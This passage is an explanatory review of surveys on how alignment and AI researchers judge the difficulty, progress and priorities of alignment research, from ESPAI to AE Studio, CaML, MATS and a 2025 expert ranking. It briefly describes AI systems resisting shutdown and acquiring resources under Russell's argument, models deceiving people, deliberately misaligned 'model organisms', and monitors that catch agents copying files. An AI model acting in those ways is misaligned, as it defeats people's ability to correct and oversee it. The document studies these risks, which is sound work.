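The organisers then asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources towards various dangers, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Takeover by misaligned AI, the danger that alignment research is meant to prevent, received a mean of −0.14, a slight lean towards fewer resources. Takeover by people using AI, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, received a mean of +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for it.

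The small negative figure doesn't show that attendees were split by when they expected AGI. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards more resources for addressing misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned quite strongly towards fewer. Urgency may explain the split, since someone who expects AGI in 2030 needs the research finished soon, whereas someone who expects it in 2040 may trust the field's normal growth to get it done in time. This is a guess, because the organisers did not collect reasons.

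A vote for fewer resources also does not mean that the research is nearly done. The question was about the "current margin", which some people may have taken to mean dividing a fixed budget and others spending new money. With a fixed budget, anyone who wants more spent on authoritarian takeover has to cut something else. One attendee said that all the listed issues deserved much more support and that the answers reflected only which ones seemed most neglected.

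The same difficulty affects the most striking result for technical work. Attendees could choose up to three of 14 sub-fields that should receive significantly more resources, and only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which put it tenth. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States all ranked higher. Attendees may have thought that technical research was going well, that it already had enough money, or that it would be late and only governments and companies could now give it the time it needed. One attendee wanted "much more" for an AI slowdown or pause because every alternative looked fragile, but it is unknown how many others reasoned this way.

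Attendees had also written memos for one another before the event. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, wrote most of the published summary, and the organisers say they checked every claim by hand. Two of the disputes in the memos concern alignment directly. One is over how well alignment is going. Some attendees thought the problem might be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour of models trained with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Others thought current models are meaningfully misaligned and that the same faults in more capable systems would threaten humanity's existence. The summary does not give the number of attendees on either side.

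The second dispute was about automated alignment research. Some memo writers treated it as a viable strategy. The sceptics doubted that it amounts to more than building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. They thought a strategy should include something "differential", meaning something that helps safety more than it helps AI capabilities. If a company simply builds a better AI researcher, that system can work on making AI more powerful as well as on making it safe, and nothing guarantees the safety work will finish first.

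The attendees broadly agreed that a shortage of talent now limits the field more than a shortage of funding. *How hard a problem is alignment?* favours speeding up alignment research by spending more, but the talent shortage makes that hard. This dispute matters a great deal because automated researchers would relieve the shortage if their work could be trusted.

### An on-track item for s-risk research

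In the summer of 2026 Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that tries to make AI systems compassionate towards all sentient beings, held two rounds of open polls on the EA Forum. It wanted to find out how the alignment community regards the issues it works on.

*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) opened its first round on 16 June. One of its statements was that partially aligned AI systems are likely to be "stable under reflection", meaning that a system that shared most but not all human values would still hold about the same values after long thought and experience. If that is true, incomplete alignment methods could be very valuable. The voter Max Clarke thought the statement almost certainly false, and expected a system to lose its human values over repeated reflection unless it was properly aligned to begin with. Peter McCluskey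 was more hopeful and thought researchers already had a decent outline of how to achieve such stability, though he was guessing at how diligently AI companies would apply it.

In the second round, CaML first put 14 statements privately to a panel of 14 people, who answered on an 11-point scale from disagreement to agreement. The panel included the writer Scott Alexander, the philosopher Jeff Sebo and researchers from Amazon, NVIDIA and the interpretability company Goodfire. According to CaML, most of the panel focus on s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, so they are not a typical group of alignment researchers. On 30 July CaML added one statement and opened the vote to everyone, and it received 1,444 votes across the 15 statements. One statement concerned deceptive AI and interpretability tools.

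Another statement, similar to AE Studio's on-track item, was that the field is making good progress on s-risks from AI and that its research is on track. CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* reports that only 3 of the 73 voters agreed, none of them strongly. The average was −2.0 on a scale from −5 to +5, and the panel also leaned towards disagreement.

Three in 73 is about 4%, but this does not support AE Studio's claim that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expect today's methods to be enough. S-risk research is a separate and much smaller field, and most of the voters probably do not work in it. On average, they disagreed that s-risk work is more important at the margin than work on existential risk in general. The statement also combines two claims and has no goal or deadline. One respondent objected that the answer depends on how one defines good progress, and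 another that the field lacks clear feedback. Voters who don't know whether s-risk research is on track have little reason to agree that it is, and CaML acknowledges that it cannot tell uncertain voters from neutral ones.

The scale may make the result look more negative than it is. Voters in CaML's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* were told that their level of agreement should express how probable they thought a statement was. During the first round, Tidmarsh had explained full agreement as "definitely true" and 30% disagreement as "probably not". On the simplest conversion, an average of −2.0 means that the average voter may have given the research about a 30% chance of being on track, even though almost nobody thought this more likely than not. This assumes that people followed the instructions, and many probably just moved the slider to a position that felt right.

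### Easier or harder than expected?

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) is a partial record of how hard people expected alignment to be, which helps in judging whether it has proved easier than expected. Eight members of the team rated how far they agreed with each of 43 arguments by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky that AGI will probably kill everyone.

They largely accepted several of his technical premises. Most agreed that training a system towards a goal does not ensure that it adopts that goal internally, and that nobody has a reliable measure of whether an output is aligned. They rejected his claim that a world that was going to survive would have a plan by now, because they did not think such a world needed the sort of plan they took him to mean. They were divided on whether the field was neglecting the most important problems. One member, commenting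 on how little anyone understood about the inner workings of neural networks, expected understanding to improve but was unsure whether it would improve in time.

The team was less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, despite agreeing with so many of his premises. Members often accepted an argument as stated but thought it less important for the overall risk than he did. According to the write-up, it would have been better to rate agreement and importance separately. In a later comment, the person who ran the poll expected that the team's opinions had stayed much the same or moved somewhat further from Yudkowsky's. Other groups asked for the template, but apparently none of them ran the survey.

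Yudkowsky argued that there will be a "first critical try" with a dangerously intelligent system, on which alignment has to work. The four members who commented mostly agreed, although two of them called this misleading. By early 2026 some researchers took a different view. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso finds alignment much easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. He does not think a single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage, since new models need enormous capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly from one to the next. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, likewise argues that safeguards can develop step by step along with the models.

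Human values also turned out to be easier to convey than many had feared. In 2019, when the most impressive systems learned by trial and error in simulated environments, leading AI researchers still debated whether machines could ever learn human values. Language models learn a great deal about them from their training text. That solves only part of the problem, because a system can understand what people want without being motivated to do it. But David Dalrymple says current models are also better aligned than he had anticipated. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, though people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped.

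Leike, Greenblatt and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, all add the reservation that nobody has yet had to oversee systems much more intelligent than people. Leike calls the current situation alignment "on easy mode", and Greenblatt expects that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also thinks problems are especially likely when systems become more powerful than humans, because they can then do far more, including deceive people about what they are doing. He has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

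This reservation is close to another of Yudkowsky's arguments, that some problems might first appear only in situations that are already dangerous. It was among the arguments the DeepMind team agreed with most in 2022, so the good news since then has not settled it. Two team members replied that researchers could study such problems earlier by producing similar ones under safe conditions. Researchers now do this with "model organisms", models they deliberately try to misalign so that they can test remedies. Hubinger values them because they let researchers try, fail and try again. Researchers do not yet know whether remedies that work on these models will also work on systems that are better at hiding their faults.

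Other researchers distinguish how hard alignment is from how likely anyone is to achieve it. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, said in December 2025 that safe and aligned AI is possible but will not happen without regulation. He estimated that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to reduce the risk to the level people accept from nuclear reactors. Greenblatt has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, but only with the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

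Michael Dickens, an independent researcher who later sat on CaML's panel, wrote in a comment on the June polls by Brazilek and colleagues that he did not expect any current alignment approach to work. He wrote that a successful approach would look completely different. If he is right, many chances to practise with today's methods will not help much.

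## Alignment questions in large surveys of AI researchers

The large surveys of AI researchers contain only a few questions about alignment. The best known of these surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It reaches a much broader group than the forum volunteers AE Studio surveyed. Grace has kept almost all of the wording the same, so the results also give some idea of how opinion has changed.

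### How ESPAI works

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading AI journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. Each person received a private link, and 2,778 (15%) responded. The 2022 round had 738 respondents, fewer than in 2023 because the researchers had written only to a random half of the authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML.

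The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and, to limit non-response bias, did not mention risk. Grace and colleagues also tested whether payment helped. They offered $50 to one small group of authors and nothing to another, found that the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, and then offered the money to everyone. (Critics have still objected to the response rate.)

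No respondent saw the whole survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that most questions went to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which let the organisers ask many more questions without making the survey longer for each person. An average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Some readers wrongly concluded from the small numbers beside individual questions that most people had skipped them.

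Because the selection is random, the people who get a question are an unbiased sample of all respondents, and the only drawback is lower precision. If 250 people answer a question and about half of them agree, the margin of error is around 6 percentage points either way. With 1,300 answers, it is a little under 3. But random selection does not remove non-response bias.

### Russell's argument and the three questions about it

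ESPAI's main questions about alignment concern an argument that Stuart Russell published in 2014. Respondents read a summary of it before they answered.

Russell worries that machines will become very good at making decisions, whether or not they are conscious. A good decision is one that serves the goal the designer specified. He sees two difficulties. First, the specified goal may not match human values, which are very hard to define precisely. Second, any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources, because both help it achieve almost any goal.

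The argument also has a mathematical part. If a system controls *n* variables but its goal depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values when this improves its score even slightly. Russell describes the result as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, a system that plans a city's deliveries might have the sole goal of minimising average delivery time, with no account of noise at night or drivers' sleep. If sending lorries through residential streets at 3 a.m. saves four seconds per parcel, the system will send them.

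Grace and colleagues then asked whether this argument points at an important problem, and how hard the problem is and how valuable it is to work on today, compared with other problems in AI. In 2023, 41% of respondents called the problem very important and another 13% called it one of the most important in the field. On difficulty, 36% called it harder than other AI problems and another 21% called it much harder. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

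The 54% who considered the problem at least very important had just read a famous colleague's argument for it, with no counterargument. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open question. Both results can be true, because a person can find an argument convincing without it being the first thing that comes to mind. But the 54% accepted the argument after reading it, and probably far fewer had been thinking about the problem beforehand.

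Russell's version of the problem is also somewhat dated. He assumes that a designer writes down a goal and the system pursues exactly that. Developers of language models do not write down a goal, and many alignment researchers worry more that training will produce a system with some other goal. Most of the DeepMind alignment team agreed in 2022 that this can happen. A respondent who rated Russell's problem as no harder than others might well have rated this second problem differently.

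### Why an important and hard problem might not be more valuable to work on

Calling a problem very important is compatible with denying that working on it is especially valuable, because the value of the work depends on how much difference it makes as well as on what a solution would be worth.

Suppose solving alignment would be worth 100 units of benefit, and a year of one researcher's work raises the chance of a solution by 0.1 percentage points. Making machine translation fully reliable would be worth only 10 units, but a year's work on it raises the chance of success by 1 percentage point. A year's work is worth 0.1 units in both cases. Someone who believed these figures should say that alignment is more important than translation, harder, and equally valuable to work on.

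The mathematician Richard Hamming argued that a problem is important to work on only if there is a way to attack it. He pointed out that time travel would have enormous consequences, but physicists are right to leave it alone because nobody knows where to begin. ESPAI's respondents evidently did not use "important" in Hamming's sense, or fewer of them would have called such a hard problem important. Their doubts about having a way to attack it would instead show up in their answers about the value of working on it. If that is what happened, many AI researchers see no promising approach, which is discouraging for alignment research.

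Other explanations are less discouraging. The question is about working on the problem "today", and the combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (machines better and cheaper than people at every task) by 2047. A researcher who expects to have 24 years might reasonably wait until she knows what such machines will look like, though alignment researchers would object that some problems take decades no matter how many people join late. Another researcher might expect AI companies to solve the problem anyway while making useful products, which would leave little for a specialist to add.

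These explanations imply quite different expectations about whether alignment will succeed. The researcher who sees no way to work on the problem expects failure unless somebody has a new idea, whereas the one who trusts ordinary product development expects success without a dedicated field. Both could give identical answers to all three questions, and Grace and colleagues did not ask for reasons.

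Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2022 rated the problem as more important, more urgent and harder than respondents had in 2016. ("Urgent" seems to refer to the question about the value of working on it today.) This is weak evidence that difficulty alone did not determine the answers about value, since those should then have fallen as the problem came to seem harder. Shorter timelines do not explain the rise either, because the date with an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2061 to 2060. Respondents may have thought the problem mattered more, or the growth of alignment research between 2016 and 2022 may have persuaded some of them that there was now something useful to do.

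### Should society give safety research more priority?

Grace and colleagues also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now. The share who answered "more" or "much more" rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

| Round | Answers to this question | Want more priority for safety research | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
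|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% | 2047 |
| 2024 | – | 72% | 2042 |

The increase between 2016 and 2022 is too large to be due to sampling error, even with only 167 and 263 answers. The increase from 2022 to 2023 is well within the margin of error. So researchers seem to have changed their minds before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The events of the following year brought the expected date of high-level machine intelligence forward by 13 years but seem to have had little further effect on this question.

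Respondents judged whether safety research should have more or less priority than it had at the time, and by 2022 the field had more people and money than in 2016. A researcher who wanted the same amount of safety work in both years should have been less likely to ask for more in 2022. The increase in the share asking for more therefore probably understates how much opinion changed.

However, the question covers far more than alignment. It defines AI safety research as any AI-related research that aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than to make them more capable. Its examples include making machine-learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, formal verification (proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified), research on long-term existential risks, and policy research on how the public can benefit from AI. In 2023 half the respondents also saw an example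 about measuring and reducing bias in AI models. This made no detectable difference to the answers, which suggests that respondents already had a broad idea of safety research. The 70% could therefore include people who wanted more work on discrimination in hiring software but had no interest in Russell's argument.

A respondent can want more priority for safety without thinking it more valuable than other work in AI. Even if alignment is only as valuable as the average AI problem, it should receive roughly an average problem's share of researchers. Its share was very small according to the older estimate of 300 alignment researchers, compared with 100,000 people working on capabilities. The safety leaders at the 2026 summit were comparing AI takeover with other dangers they took seriously, and they leaned slightly towards giving it fewer resources. The two groups do not necessarily disagree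 about how much safety research there should be.

### The 2024 round

AI Impacts conducted the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The figures here come from press accounts of the paper. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023 and received 2,052 responses (10%). It then excluded people it had invited by mistake, almost a quarter of respondents, and analysed the remaining 1,580.

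Of these respondents, 72% wanted more or much more safety research, a share that has hardly changed since 2022. Portfolio does not report how they answered the questions on Russell's argument, so views of the problem's difficulty can be compared only up to the 2023 round.

The 2024 respondents also rated how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Two of these describe failures of alignment: a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe, and AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce people's role in making decisions. Of the respondents, 46% had substantial or extreme concern about the first and 43% about the second, compared with 83% for the spread of false information such as deepfakes and 77% for the manipulation of public opinion. The ranking was similar in 2023, when the catastrophe came seventh of eleven scenarios for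 extreme concern and the loss of human influence came tenth.

These ratings do not show that most researchers expect alignment to succeed. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario can be concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. Deepfakes already exist, so a respondent who thought misaligned AI would be far worse, but was unsure it would arrive within thirty years, could easily rate deepfakes as the greater concern.

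A small, more recent poll also found that alignment was not researchers' main worry. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes a survey of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. Of these researchers, 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, 28.2% named economic and political effects, and fewer named alignment problems. With a sample this small, these figures could be off by nine or ten percentage points even if Cybernews had chosen the respondents at random.

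### The chance that people lose control

Grace and colleagues also gave each ESPAI respondent one of three versions of a question about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In the version closest to alignment, respondents estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control future advanced AI systems. In 2023, 661 people answered that version, and 51% of them put the chance at 10% or more.

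Conjecture used almost the same wording when it polled its own staff that April. Their median was 70%, while the median among ESPAI's respondents was about 10%. The two polls were only six months apart, so this roughly 60-point gap must come mainly from who was asked. Employees of a company founded to prevent such a catastrophe were likely to give high estimates.

Another result from the same survey limits how literally one can take the ESPAI figure. A separate random group estimated the chance that future AI advances would lead to the same outcome for any reason. Since this includes loss of control, its probability cannot be lower, yet only 47% of this group gave at least 10%. The difference is small enough to be chance, but one would expect clearly higher answers to the broader question. Perhaps naming a specific cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

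By the end of 2024, the median answer to the broader question had risen from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech account, gives the same median and a mean of about 18%. The increase could mean that researchers had become more pessimistic about alignment, but it could equally reflect greater concern about misuse, earlier expected dates for powerful systems, or a change in who chose to respond.

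Greater concern did not lead a majority to favor slowing down. Grace and colleagues asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2023, 35% chose a slower rate than the current one and 39% a faster one. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 34% chose each, though the share wanting "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%. A few months after the 2023 round, more than 60% of AE Studio's respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. The questions differ, but the step AE Studio asked about was more drastic and still had much more support. Alignment researchers and AI researchers in general did not share a view of how much time was needed.

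### How familiar are AI researchers with the alignment problem?

If AI researchers know little about alignment, their opinions of its difficulty are weaker evidence. In Field's survey, 78% of the experts agreed that AI researchers should worry about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources.

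In Russell's argument, instrumental convergence explains why a badly specified goal could be dangerous and not merely inconvenient. If a delivery system wakes people at night, it is a nuisance that the city can switch off. The problem is much more serious if the system also has reason to prevent anyone from doing so. Most of Field's experts accepted that catastrophic risks deserve attention but did not know the term "instrumental convergence", which names one of the main reasons for expecting those risks.

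Researchers who didn't know the name may still have come across the idea, perhaps in a talk or a novel. But ESPAI respondents, who could read about the idea in plain language, also seem to have found it less convincing than other claims about AI. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked how likely each of eleven traits was to appear in at least some of the leading AI systems of 2043. Only "take actions to attain power" had a median answer below an even chance.

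Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in 2022, explaining the arguments for an alignment problem and inviting objections. More of the researchers had heard of AI safety than of AI alignment, and they were divided on whether the arguments were sound. Some thought that the normal course of AI development would solve the problem. Others replied that people have alignment problems too, and that society manages to live with them.

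The interviews show that unfamiliarity does not account for all of the scepticism in the large surveys, since some researchers still rejected the argument after discussing it. Their belief that normal development will be enough is a fairly optimistic prediction about success, but it would not appear as optimism about alignment research. Someone who held it might answer in ESPAI that alignment is not especially valuable to work on.

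Of the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, 55% also said that people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". These respondents may have been thinking more of the general public than of their colleagues.

In the 2023 round, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or disempowerment was 9% among respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. As with Field's correlations, thinking about the question could raise people's estimates, or higher estimates could lead people to think about it more.

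A table in the paper's appendix appears to show a much larger effect, but it conflicts with another table. In the first, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. In the second, the median for what seems to be the same group is 5%. If 71% had given more than 10%, the median would be above 10%, so at least one table must be wrong. The smaller difference between 9% and 5% is safer to use.

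### Difficulty and priority are not dates

These surveys asked AI researchers how hard and important the alignment problem is, how much priority it deserves, and how bad the consequences of AI might be. None asked when researchers expect alignment to be solved, or whether they expect this to happen before powerful systems arrive. Two researchers who both expect high-level machine intelligence in 2047 could give identical answers even if one expects alignment to be solved in 2040 and the other in 2070.

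The difficulty question comes closest to an estimate of time. In 2023 the combined forecasts gave each of 33 tasks, out of 39, at least an even chance of being feasible for AI within ten years. The tasks included folding laundry and building a payment website from scratch. A majority of respondents also said that Russell's problem was harder than other problems in AI. Together these results don't show that respondents expected it to take more than ten years, because "other problems in AI" probably did not mean those 39 tasks, and difficulty only partly determines how long a problem takes. The number of people working on it also matters, so a hard problem may be solved before an easier one that far fewer people work on.

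ESPAI asks when powerful systems will arrive, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years when asked the fixed-probabilities version of the question, and within 34 years when asked the fixed-years version. Grace and colleagues found a wider gap between questions about tasks and questions about occupations. The 2024 respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, but of the automation of every occupation only by 2098. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, and AI Impacts does not know why the dates are so far apart. Alignment researchers would have about 18 years if the deadline is the 2042 date and more than 70 if it is the 2098 date.

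## How researchers rate the promise of each research direction

Respondents to AE Studio's survey in early 2024 found testing and studying existing models more promising than theory. A survey of 53 experts a year later split the field into much narrower areas. Evaluations again ranked high, but not all areas of interpretability ranked near the top, and agent foundations did not rank at the very bottom.

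### AE Studio's ranking

Berg and colleagues report that alignment researchers were most excited about evaluations and interpretability, followed by methods for controlling or editing existing models, such as removing deception, fine-tuning a model or making its goals more robust. "Make the AI solve it" approaches came third, and theoretical work came last.

AE Studio took these four categories from the 2023 edition of Arb Research's annual catalogue. The "make the AI solve it" category includes scalable oversight. The theory category includes agent foundations, provably safe designs, corrigibility (getting a system to accept correction or shutdown) and research on cooperation among AI systems.

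Each category includes several kinds of work. The item on control, for example, covered "controlling the AI (deception, model edits, value alignment, goal robustness)", so a respondent who thought research on deception was promising but value alignment was hopeless had to give both the same answer. If AE Studio worded its other items the same way, evaluations and interpretability shared an item, and the ranking doesn't show which one respondents preferred.

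The third category has a similar problem. AE Studio names superalignment, OpenAI's programme for using AI to align AI, as its most prominent example. Respondents who distrusted OpenAI's plan may therefore have rated the whole category lower, including oversight research that relies on human judges. OpenAI no longer has a Superalignment team, and Arb Research found no named successor in 2025. Arb Research has also regrouped its catalogue since 2023. Some work on debate and weak-to-strong supervision now appears under "black-box safety", which covers methods that work on a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Anyone who repeated AE Studio's question with the new headings would be asking about different groups of work.

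AE Studio ranked the directions by converting each answer into points, from −2 for "very unpromising" to +2 for "very promising", and adding them up. This method can place a direction with broad but mild approval above one that a minority strongly favors. For example, a direction that 100 people all call "somewhat promising" gets 100 points, while one that 30 people call "very promising" and 70 give the middle answer gets only 60. This may have lowered theory's score. Berg and colleagues say only that respondents were less excited about theory than about the other categories, so its last place doesn't mean that they thought it unpromising.

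AE Studio found that respondents who tended to prefer a smaller sum of money soon over a larger sum later rated theory slightly higher. The correlation was 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in ratings, and with so many traits and questions compared, a few correlations of this size would turn up by chance. AE Studio suggests that people who care less about the future feel less urgency, so they are happier with work that has no immediate use. The opposite result would have been just as easy to explain, since impatient people might want quick results.

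### Applicants and mentors at MATS

MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Ryan Kidd replied to AE Studio's post on the programme's behalf and reported that its summer 2024 applicants and prospective mentors had similar priorities. Both groups preferred research on understanding existing models, such as interpretability and evaluations, followed by work on controlling AI or making it solve alignment, and lastly theory, including agent foundations and cooperative AI. Kidd combined the two middle categories, so his comparison supports the top and bottom of AE Studio's ranking but not the order in between.

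The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the two groups overlap. MATS was the second most popular choice for the donations that AE Studio made on respondents' behalf, so many respondents probably had some connection with it. Applicants' interests also depend on practical needs as well as on what they think will work. They need a mentor, a project they can finish in a few months and a good chance of a job afterwards. Kidd remarked that funders seem to set a high bar for speculative research into new paradigms. An applicant who thought agent foundations was the most promising direction might still reasonably apply to work on interpretability.

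Kidd's figures also allow a check on whether AE Studio's ranking depends on who answered. Among 719 MATS applicants who gave their gender, interest in mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers networks, leaned most heavily towards men, while interest in cooperative AI leaned towards women. Men outnumbered women by about nine to one among AE Studio's respondents, but by only 2.6 to one among the summer 2024 MATS applicants. If AE Studio's ranking had depended mainly on the shortage of women among its respondents, the MATS applicants should have produced a different one.

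Despite low interest in agent foundations, MATS's *Summer 2026*, a description of a recent cohort, still lists it as a research topic alongside interpretability, control, evaluations, governance and cybersecurity.

### The 2025 survey of research priorities

The most detailed ratings come from *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a project led by staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It collected opinions on 105 areas of AI reliability and security research between December 2024 and March 2025. This subject is wider than alignment, so the list includes the physical protection of data centres as well as alignment topics such as debate and decision theory.

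Experts rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a five-point scale. The first, on importance, was that resolving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage). The second, on tractability, was that a further $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a promise score. Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion averaged 4.75 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, giving a promise score of 20.19.

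The maximum score is 25. An area gets 9 points if everyone is neutral on both statements and 16 if everyone agrees with both, so scores between 9 and 16 are mildly favourable, even for areas in the lower half of the list. Because the scores measure agreement with the statements, 20.19 does not mean an 81% chance of success.

O'Brien and colleagues had sorted the areas into 20 categories. Each respondent chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them, skipping any they did not know well enough. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 (about 10%) took part. Roughly half were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or for non-profits. The respondents made 546 assessments, about ten each, for an average of only 5.2 per area. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas with two or fewer ratings on either question, including everything on fairness, accountability,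 ethics and privacy. That left 76 areas in the ranking.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
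| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 7–8 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 10 |
| 45 | Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 12 |
| 53 | Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 | 10 |
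| 59 | Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 11 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 6–7 |
| 69 | Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 | 10 |
| 76 | Optimisation and loss landscape analysis | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

Six of the top ten areas concern tests for dangerous capabilities. The bottom three are theories of why neural networks learn as well as they do, which few people regard as alignment research. The respondents also named 16 research directions that were missing from the list of 105 areas.

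### How much one rating can matter

The top five areas had between three and nine raters each, so a single person could change the order considerably. Four people rated the importance of tests for deception, and their average of 4.75 means that three strongly agreed and one agreed. If one of the three had been neutral instead, the average would have been 4.25 and the promise score 4.25 × 4.25 = 18.06, which would have moved the area from third place to joint eighth.

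First place is just as insecure, because only three people rated the importance of forecasting new capabilities, and all of them gave it 5. If one of them had given it a 4, its promise score would have fallen from 21.25 to 19.83 and it would have come third. A 3 would have put it sixth. An area's position is more stable when more people rate it. For example, research on detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities came sixth with 16 raters. If one of them had rated its importance one point lower, its score would have fallen by 0.27 and it would have dropped one place.

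The order of the top ten therefore means very little, and O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional. Bigger differences are more reliable. For example, embedded agency's 22 ratings from 11 people fell 15 points short of an average of 4 on both questions, which is more than one harsh respondent could have caused.

Ratings are also hard to compare across categories because respondents chose which areas to rate, and nobody rated the whole list. The people who rated one category may have been more generous than those who rated another. There is some evidence that this effect is not very large. The few people who rated the category containing the top area gave another area in it, the theoretical limits of the transformer design behind language models, an average importance of only 2.33, so they were evidently willing to give low ratings to work in their own subject.

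Some high ratings came with reservations. One respondent worried that forecasting new capabilities would also help developers advance them, which could cancel out the safety benefit.

### Oversight, interpretability and theory

The fourth-placed area, which has "oversight" in its name, covers automated tools that track what AI agents do. Such a tool could detect an agent copying files it has no reason to touch. Scalable oversight is a separate category, and its five areas ranked much lower. Debate came 32nd, and better ways of finding out what people want came 43rd. Iterated distillation and amplification, in which researchers split hard tasks into easier ones and use weaker systems to train stronger successors, came 47th. Recursive reward modelling, a related method, came 63rd, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback 69th.

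O'Brien and colleagues recommend in their summary that funders support "scalable oversight tools", citing high promise and strong expert consensus. That description fits the monitoring of agents, which researchers rated highly and which was among the areas with the least disagreement, but it does not fit the survey's scalable oversight category.

Interpretability topics received a wide range of scores. Checking whether interpretability methods are reliable, and whether they still work when researchers use them to change a model, came 13th. Training models to be easier to interpret came 27th, and eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to reveal what it knows but does not report) came 39th. Feature and circuit analysis is the core of the ambitious reverse-engineering programme, one of the largest interpretability agendas. It came 60th, one place below embedded agency, a central topic of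 agent foundations.

Respondents disagreed sharply about the importance of feature and circuit analysis. Its seven importance ratings had a mean of 3.43 and a variance of 2.95, as would happen if two people answered 5, three answered 4 and two answered 1. Some raters apparently thought success would matter a great deal, and others thought it would hardly matter. Respondents agreed much more about validating and applying interpretability. Parts of the field have since moved in that direction. In a 2025 publication listed by Arb Research, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a network's activity into components, after negative results on practical tasks.

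Agent foundations did not have its own category. The closest areas were decision theory and rational agency (53rd) and embedded agency (59th), which studies agents that must reason about a world they are part of. For each area, both averages were slightly above neutral. O'Brien and colleagues write that theoretical approaches clustered at the bottom, but their examples are theories of deep learning, such as explanations of why very large networks do not simply memorise their training data. Only three people rated each of these examples, compared with ten or eleven for each of the two agency areas.

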